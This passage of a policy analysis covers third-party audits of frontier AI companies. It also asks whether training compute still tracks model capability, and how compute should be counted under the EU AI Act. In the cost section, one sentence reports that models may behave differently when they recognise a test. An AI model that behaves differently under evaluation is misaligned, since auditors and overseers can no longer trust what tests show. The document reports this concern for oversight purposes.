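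Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor bring in specialists, such as security testers and biologists, and would train academics to help. They think this should make AAL-1 audits possible for most leading developers fairly soon, but accept that there aren't enough auditors to examine all of them at the highest levels.

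An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting before collapsing in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues suggest other sources of money, such as insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but say there is little evidence about which would work best. They would also limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client and restrict how staff move between auditors and clients.

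METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to come back. A legal right of access, like the AI Office's power to order an evaluation, would address this dependence on permission better than changing who pays.

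Evaluators can also become too friendly with the people they are checking. Six METR employees have been working with company equipment and office space at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Chiodo warns that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights will find it harder to criticise them, but also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating the auditors regularly, or having a second team check the first team's conclusions, would help.

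### Secrecy, standards and cost

A company that opens its records to auditors risks leaking valuable secrets, so it will want some control over what they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

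Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, still expects political and commercial interests to influence redactions. Brundage and colleagues would let an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions and give regulators the full report in some cases. Even a redacted audit report is better than the company's own account alone, because at least one outsider has seen the evidence.

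Auditors also lack an agreed standard to audit against. Current laws often require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain, so an auditor might certify that a company faithfully follows a weak policy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a first standard that covers topics such as conflicts of interest and evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. Companies have written guidance too, such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents third-party assessments as a complement to developers' internal ones, for use "where appropriate", a much smaller role than Brundage and colleagues propose.

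Someone also has to check the auditors. Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, raises this problem about the White House agreement in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one the United States created after Enron to inspect financial auditors. It would set standards, repeat some audits to check the results, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

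Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so Chiodo wants auditors to find ways of observing them when they don't.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for small ones. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would be about 4% to 9% of the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for renting the chips for a run at 10^25 FLOP, and a much smaller share of the cost of a run the size of Grok 4's. A start-up that has spent $500,000 fine-tuning an existing model could pay as much for the audit as it did for the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small companies might decide not to launch a product.

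### Auditors still need a rule about whom to audit

If audits remain voluntary, the companies that most need one can decline. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had established relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. The researchers knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Careful companies may also pay for scrutiny that their competitors avoid.

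Compulsory audits need a cut-off because auditing everyone would be impractical. If the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right, even one AAL-1 audit of each would cost $50 million to $100 million in total, and there are thousands of smaller models. Illinois plans to use compute and revenue to decide which companies need its annual audits.

Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by performance, although this means that models must be tested before anyone can tell which companies to audit. The definition would also miss a specialised biology model that does badly on general tests, so they suggest that a law could add separate thresholds for particular dangers. They accept that compute, revenue and spending are often easier for regulators to use and for companies to predict.

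The choice is therefore more about what a threshold should measure than whether to have one. A compute threshold could direct auditors to the right companies if the models trained with the most compute are still usually the most capable.

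## Does training compute still predict what a model can do?

People who disagree about whether training compute still predicts capability are often arguing about two different claims. One is that a given amount of compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, no longer corresponds to a fixed level of capability, and the evidence for this is overwhelming. The other is that compute no longer identifies the leading models of the day. This is harder to judge, mostly because the leading developers keep their compute figures private.

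The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because cheaper chips and better training methods have two effects, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can afford to reach any given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can build better models than before (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, many more people could afford that accuracy, but anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could train a better classifier.

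Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the biggest spenders' models and then spread to others. A compute threshold would then catch a dangerous capability when it is new but miss it later. The biggest spenders also lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little to gain. Some dangerous tasks may have a ceiling too. Once a model can talk an amateur through a known procedure for making a toxin, a better model may add little danger.

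### Better algorithms and better data

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly training methods had improved. It found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year.

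Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold a year from a weighted average across capability levels and 16-fold from the median.

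If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take this much after t years:

compute needed = 10^25 / g^t

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
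| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could reach the same capability with half the threshold's compute after a year. The highest rate can't plausibly last three years, because it would reduce the compute needed to 8 × 10^19 FLOP, about what a single A100 chip can perform in three days at peak speed.

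The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. A common method is to find the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far and measure how fast that minimum falls. This often leaves only a handful of models to fit a line through. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold improvement over a year. Some statistical models wrongly assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and correcting for this could lower one published estimate by up to a factor of nine.

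Comparing GPT-4 with Phi-4 gives a rate of improvement between the older and newer estimates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, the first version of GPT-4 scores 126, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Phi-4, a small model that Microsoft released 21 months later, scores 131 with 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Microsoft therefore at least matched GPT-4's score with about one twenty-third of the compute, roughly a 6-fold improvement in compute efficiency each year.

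### Who benefits from better methods?

If better methods help large training runs more than small ones, small developers will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing recent innovations one at a time from a small modern language model. Most of the innovations had individually less than doubled the model's efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design called an LSTM, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold.

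Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolating to the much larger models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold total improvement. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which help larger models more. They conclude that progress at small scales has been far slower than people assumed, and that progress has favoured developers with more compute.

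*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and models an extreme version of it, in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to use them. If that were true, small competitors would struggle to match large training runs.

However, Gundlach and colleagues used no more than about 10^18 FLOP in any experiment and extrapolated to 10^23. They also left out post-training and relied on other studies to estimate the effect of better data. Epoch AI thinks better data explain much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It cites the Phi models as an example of how much a developer can gain from synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models. Some of Phi-4's efficiency therefore probably came from larger models whose training compute isn't counted in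 Phi-4's total.

### Distillation and the DeepSeek case

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and scores 140 on the ECI, compared with 143 for o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. By these estimates, DeepSeek nearly matched o1 within months using about a tenth of the training compute, and less than half of the European threshold.

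R1 was efficient partly because DeepSeek had developed its own cheaper training methods and, like OpenAI, had worked out how to use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. Epoch AI suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may also have helped. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its Claude models.

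DeepSeek also trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs and published the results. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is the set of difficult science questions that Hobbhahn and colleagues used in their capability formula.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
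| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

This kind of training takes very little compute. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, one pass through that much text takes:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

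Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, so the distillation would add about 0.02% to the total. A regulator who looked only at training compute would see almost no difference between a model that can reason at length and one that can't.

These benchmarks exaggerate the benefit, though. The models distilled from R1 did well in mathematics, where distillation works best, but the smaller ones did much worse. Distilled models also tend to do badly on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer match a leading model's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. For a narrow skill, the reduction can be much larger. This matters for safety because someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need a model that is good at unrelated tasks.

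Distillation mostly helps followers because the teacher has to exist first. A leading company can also distil from its own models, however, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 came partly from GPT-4.5. A company could keep its largest model for internal use and release a smaller student with a much lower FLOP count. The best model on the market might then not be an especially large one, although a larger model would still lie behind it. (Whether the teacher's compute should count towards the student's total is partly a legal question.)

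DeepSeek's later models strengthen the case against a fixed threshold. Between December 2024 and December 2025, its main model improved from 133 to 146 on the ECI, while Epoch AI's compute estimate rose only from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. By comparison, OpenAI used about 18 times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4 and gained 12 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is estimated at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold.

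### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning counts towards a model's training compute, but it weakens the link between compute and capability because each operation has recently raised capability much more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

Around September 2024, developers found ways to teach models to reason at length with reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get equally good results by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* rates reasoning models as big an improvement as the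 transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a model that outperforms its predecessor despite probably using less training compute. It scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the 3.8 × 10^26 it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure speculative but considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more. Earlier GPT models had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend.

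According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used the new techniques on a smaller model because it was under pressure from competitors, and applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time, data and experimentation. This explanation does not imply that large training runs have stopped producing better models. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Much of this went to experiments, which a count of the final training run leaves out.

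On this view, the drop was temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing their reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. This was cheap while reinforcement learning made up 1% of training compute, but at that rate it soon takes up most of the budget. After that, tripling reinforcement learning nearly triples the total training compute a developer has to pay for. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

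GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with a score of 166, but the largest training run for which Epoch AI has a compute figure is still Grok 4's, so the prediction remains unconfirmed. Reinforcement learning's current share of training compute is also unknown. Erben and colleagues give a share of 20% for all of DeepSeek-R1's post-training, but that figure dates from early 2025, and too few developers publish figures to establish a trend since then.

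### Longer reasoning in place of training

A user can also make up for less training by letting the model work longer on each answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord draws on earlier research which found that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute. Ord suggests a rule of thumb between those values, which can be written as:

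equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The formula gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. A model at a tenth of the European threshold would then perform like one above the old American threshold. The result depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 0.5 gives 10^26 FLOP, and an exponent of 1 gives 10^28.

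For a smaller step, the formula implies that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 27 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^25. Suppose the smaller model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and normally writes 500 tokens per answer. Each token takes 2 operations per parameter, so an ordinary answer takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP and a long one takes about 1.1 × 10^15. The developer saved 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training, so the trade-off would reduce its total compute until it had produced nearly nine billion long answers, even if a larger model needed no more compute to run.

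A company that serves hundreds of millions of people could reach that number within weeks, so it has a good reason to train the larger model. An attacker who needs only a few thousand answers will find inference far cheaper. Inference compute is therefore a bigger problem for a threshold meant to catch dangerous uses than for one meant to identify the main commercial models.

The formula doesn't work for every task. Extra reasoning helps most with long, methodical tasks and tasks where the model can check its answer, such as mathematics and programming. It helps much less when the task requires knowledge the model lacks. Many techniques also plateau, so Ord doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But developers have been raising these limits quickly, and OpenAI has shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning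 model, o1-mini.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that inference and reinforcement learning strengthen each other. Early models gained little from extra thinking time, but reinforcement learning taught later ones to use it well. It also warns that attackers may turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because longer reasoning narrows their gap with the best closed models and they have no company safeguards to get around. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training compute is still useful as a first filter, but regulators also need rules for inference.

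With more inference compute, a smaller model can match what a larger one did last year. But the leading developers can also use more inference compute, so the smaller model will overtake today's larger models only if they gain less from the same increase.

### Compute no longer marks a fixed level of capability

Compute still predicts capability well among models that one developer trains in the same way. In Epoch AI's data, the three sizes of Llama 3.1 used 1.2 × 10^24, 7.9 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and scored 116, 126 and 129. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that within both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the length of task that models can complete also grew steadily with training compute on a logarithmic scale.

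Training compute predicts capability much less well across developers and over time. Five months after Meta released Llama 3.1, Phi-4 outscored all three Llama sizes with less training compute than the smallest. So a FLOP count is a fairly weak guide to a model's capability unless one also knows when and how the developer trained it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates the effects of compute, release date, developer and model-specific factors on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. Compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance across all the models. Even among models from the same company, and after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

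Mertens and colleagues also found that the compute needed to reach a low fixed score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

The table shows that training compute corresponds poorly to capability across models released over a few years. The ECI scores are uncertain by several points, so small differences between models mean little.

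| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
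| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, roughly matched Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute. Of the six models in the table that score 138 or more, four either fall below the European threshold or used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

A threshold can safely miss models that are only as good as GPT-4, assuming that GPT-4 isn't especially dangerous. The risk is that a leading model gains a new and dangerous capability, which other developers then reproduce with less compute. Suppose the capability first appears in a model trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as GPT-5. Developers could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 22 months at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, or after about 10 months if the compute required falls 10-fold a year, which is Epoch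 AI's best guess. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5's overall score in less than six months.

Epoch AI predicts in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that capabilities will be widely available, without restrictions, less than a year after they appear at the frontier. A fixed compute threshold therefore gives regulators some warning of a new danger but can't keep it under supervision for long.

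### Does compute still pick out the leading models?

Critics sometimes answer this question with evidence that smaller models can reach a fixed level of capability over time. Hooker, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, points out that the small model Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, which has over twenty times as many parameters but came out two years earlier. This shows that small models catch up with older large ones, but it doesn't show that they beat the largest models of their own time.

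Mertens and colleagues provide the best statistical evidence that compute still matters at the frontier, where they find it explains 80% to 90% of performance. In their data, ten times as much compute multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would score about 69%. The best model was Llama 2 70B at the start of the study period and GPT-4.5 at the end, and the growth in compute between them more than accounts for the whole improvement.

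There are three reasons to treat this result with caution. Mertens and colleagues assume that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's figure and the rest of their analysis unchanged, compute accounts for about 84% of the improvement between the two models, rather than more than 100%. Extra compute also improved large models less. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase would raise a score of 50% to only about 61%. Most importantly, they excluded reasoning models, and their data end in March 2025, before GPT-5. They report that when the ten excluded reasoning models are added, compute accounts for less of the progress at the frontier but is still the largest factor.

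The results from 2025 are harder to reconcile with the claim that the largest training runs produce the best models. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the three largest runs in Epoch AI's data were those for Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. GPT-5 scored higher than all three, so a regulator who examined only the model with the largest training run would have missed it.

Training compute has been better at separating the leading group of models from the rest than at ranking them, and regulators who only want that separation don't need an exact ranking. Since GPT-4's release, no model that Epoch AI estimates at less than 10^25 FLOP has topped the ECI, and GPT-5 was still well above that level. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a score of 148, the leading American models were already at about 154.

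The margin is small, however. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, since January 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and Epoch AI finds that every frontier model in that period came from the United States. Open-weight and Chinese models overlap heavily with the models below 10^25 FLOP, though the groups aren't identical. The gap between open and closed models is somewhat wider on cyber skills alone, at six to seven months as of October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This may be because developers of smaller models aim for good results on popular benchmarks, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

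SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the gap as cyclical. A leading company jumps ahead with an advance, such as reasoning models, and other companies then work out how it was done and catch up. This fits 2025 well, when the new reasoning technique briefly mattered more than the size of the training run.

The companies that start each cycle usually have the most total compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They need the extra compute mainly for experiments. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company's total compute may therefore be a better predictor of whether it will lead than the size of any one training run. This is an argument for the company-based trigger that Ball and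 Ramakrishnan propose.

Nobody outside the companies can properly check whether the link between training compute and leading performance recovered in 2026, because none of the ten highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's data to May 2026 has a training compute estimate. Epoch AI has estimates for several of the cheaper open-weight models, but those matter least to this claim. Training compute can be hard to calculate even when a model's weights are open. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, although Moonshot published these results itself. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but that number isn't enough to calculate its training compute, which depends on how many parameters it uses for each token and how much data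 it was trained on.

Training compute still seems to separate the leading group of models from most others, but it is a poor guide to how models rank within that group. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can be only a few months behind the leading group.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the 20 most capable models on a given date with the 20 trained on the most compute. Compute would be a useful first filter if most models appeared on both lists and the other capable ones were still well above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but not if several of the most capable models were below it. Someone would need to repeat the comparison about every six months, because a single one might fall in the middle of a cycle like the one in 2025.

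The AI Office is in a good position to do this because providers have to report the training compute of models above the threshold, and outsiders can often estimate it for open-weight models below the threshold. The capability tests would need unfamiliar questions, plenty of time for every model to reason, and a separate part for dangerous skills such as hacking.

An experiment could show whether GPT-5's low training compute reflected OpenAI's circumstances or a decline in the value of large training runs. A developer would train two models with the same data, methods and proportion of reinforcement learning, one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 5 × 10^25. If the larger model were clearly better even when both could reason at length, developers would still have a strong reason to train large models, and the leaders would probably remain above the threshold. If the two were nearly equal,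 the case for using compute as a filter would be much weaker.

Few outsiders could afford that experiment, but the leading developers probably have similar results already, since they routinely train smaller models to plan larger ones. An auditor with access to those results could compare them without publishing the company's methods.

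## Can training compute be counted and checked?

Comparing the most capable models with the largest training runs works only if developers count the same operations and report them honestly. Counting is easy for a model trained on public text in one long run. It is harder when developers use other models to generate the training data, as teachers, or as a source of some of the parameters, because they must decide whether to count those models' compute in the new model's total. Two careful companies could decide differently and put the same model on opposite sides of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

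### What belongs in the total

According to recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative compute covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. By default, a developer would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the model it deploys. For doubtful cases, it would ask two questions:

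- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either is yes, the computation counts.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training the network on the result took only about 10^11 FLOP. The search changed no parameters, but its results depended on how well the program played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program. Erben and colleagues therefore count the search, which made up more than 99% of the compute. The same reasoning applies to the attempts that a language model writes during reinforcement learning.

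To limit paperwork, one proposal would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about a particular one. A regulator might have good reason to ask, because a technique that uses little compute can still improve a model. For example, a late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, taught it to prefer the better of two answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

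The European Commission's guidelines define training compute somewhat more broadly for the 10^25 threshold than for the 10^23 threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, where the 10^23 threshold is used, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts.

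*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses while developing the final system, because a narrow definition gives developers a reason to move work outside it.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission (10^25 threshold) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model itself | Count | Count | Count |
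| Writing private synthetic data | Leave out | Count, including discarded samples | Count |
| Running a teacher model during distillation | Count | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Training the teacher | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless it was already openly available |
| Abandoned branches and failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out if they only taught the researchers something | Count |
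| Training done only to reduce risks | Count | Count if it updates parameters | Leave out |

The last row concerns incentives. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that reduces risks without improving capabilities, so that developers don't skip safety training to stay below a threshold. Erben and colleagues object that safety work is often hard to separate from work that improves capabilities. The exemption probably isn't worth the disputes it would cause, at least while safety training uses little compute. If all of Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on example answers had been for safety, exempting it would have lowered the model's total training compute by about 1%.

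### Synthetic data and teachers

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Another of the company's models, with 200 billion parameters, wrote 2 trillion of those tokens, and the company kept only one in ten of the tokens it wrote. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, so generating the data took:

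2 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Erben and colleagues would count 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the new model, which is below the European threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, because the company must include the compute used to generate the 18 trillion tokens it discarded. If the data had been publicly accessible, the Commission would exclude the compute used to generate it, because nobody can reliably distinguish it from other public text.

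Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data because a developer can store the data and use it to train many models, as with human-written text. That compute is also hard to trace. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, was made using 17 models, many of them closed and with secret compute figures. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, so the Commission's rule is closer to the law.

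Distillation raises a similar problem, because the student model's total depends on how much of the teacher model's compute is counted. In one form of distillation, the teacher gives the student its probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose a student with 50 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 400 billion parameters processes all of them. Training the student takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and running the teacher takes 4 × 10^24, for a total of 5.5 × 10^24. If the developer also trained the teacher, on 20 trillion tokens, that took another 4.8 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would include the teacher's training, which brings the student's total to about 5.4 × 10^25.

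Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute used to run a frozen teacher, one that doesn't change while the student learns. That fits their second question if the teacher responds to the student's own answers. But if the teacher processes a fixed set of texts, its output is the same for every student, and under their test that compute seems not to count.

Casper and colleagues reasonably count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, since much of the student's ability comes from that training. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which they say helped to teach V3. But their rule can greatly overstate what a student can do. It would add all of R1's training compute to the total for the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, although that model did far worse than R1 on tests.

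Casper and colleagues exempt from the count openly available models and data that the developer gets for free, but suggest that regulators might still count resources that the same developer released shortly before, for example in the previous six months. A developer that pays to use another company's closed model may not know how much compute it is using, but it does know the price. This is one reason they recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which could bring a model under the law.

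### Ten models combined into one

If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them, the result could count as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Under the proposal by Erben and colleagues, the count depends on how the developer combines them.

If a developer merges models by averaging their parameters, this counting method would add up the compute used to train all of them, counting any shared training once. Ten models trained separately with 10^25 FLOP each would total 10^26 FLOP. If the ten instead started from a shared base that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and each then received another 10^24, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

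If the developer instead uses the ten models as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, the paper would count only the compute used to train the largest one, so the total would be 10^25 FLOP plus any further training. It reasons that combining the models mostly brings together existing abilities and doesn't create new ones. The paper admits that this rule could understate the total and says regulators should reconsider it if developers exploit it.

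The European Commission counts the compute behind all the combined parameters in both cases, which gives 10^26 FLOP. This probably overstates the resulting model's capability because merging brings diminishing returns, as Erben and colleagues point out. But they make the same point about averaged models, whose compute they still add up, so diminishing returns are a weak reason for treating the two cases differently. The Commission's rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide which kind of combination a new technique resembles.

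In answer to Hooker's question about products that pass a request through several separate models, Erben and colleagues wouldn't add up the models' training compute. They argue that such a group is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its models does.

Compute is simpler to calculate for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, trained as a single model from the start, because only the parameters used for each token count. A model that uses 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Mistakenly counting all 400 billion would give 3.6 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines give a formula that uses total parameters, but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

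### Counting what the chips did

A developer can also estimate training compute without knowing anything about the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the speed the chips achieve in practice as a share of their peak speed. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. It falls short of 100% because chips spend much of their time moving data through memory or waiting for earlier steps to finish.

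Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so one can work out how long the run should have taken. At 40% utilisation:

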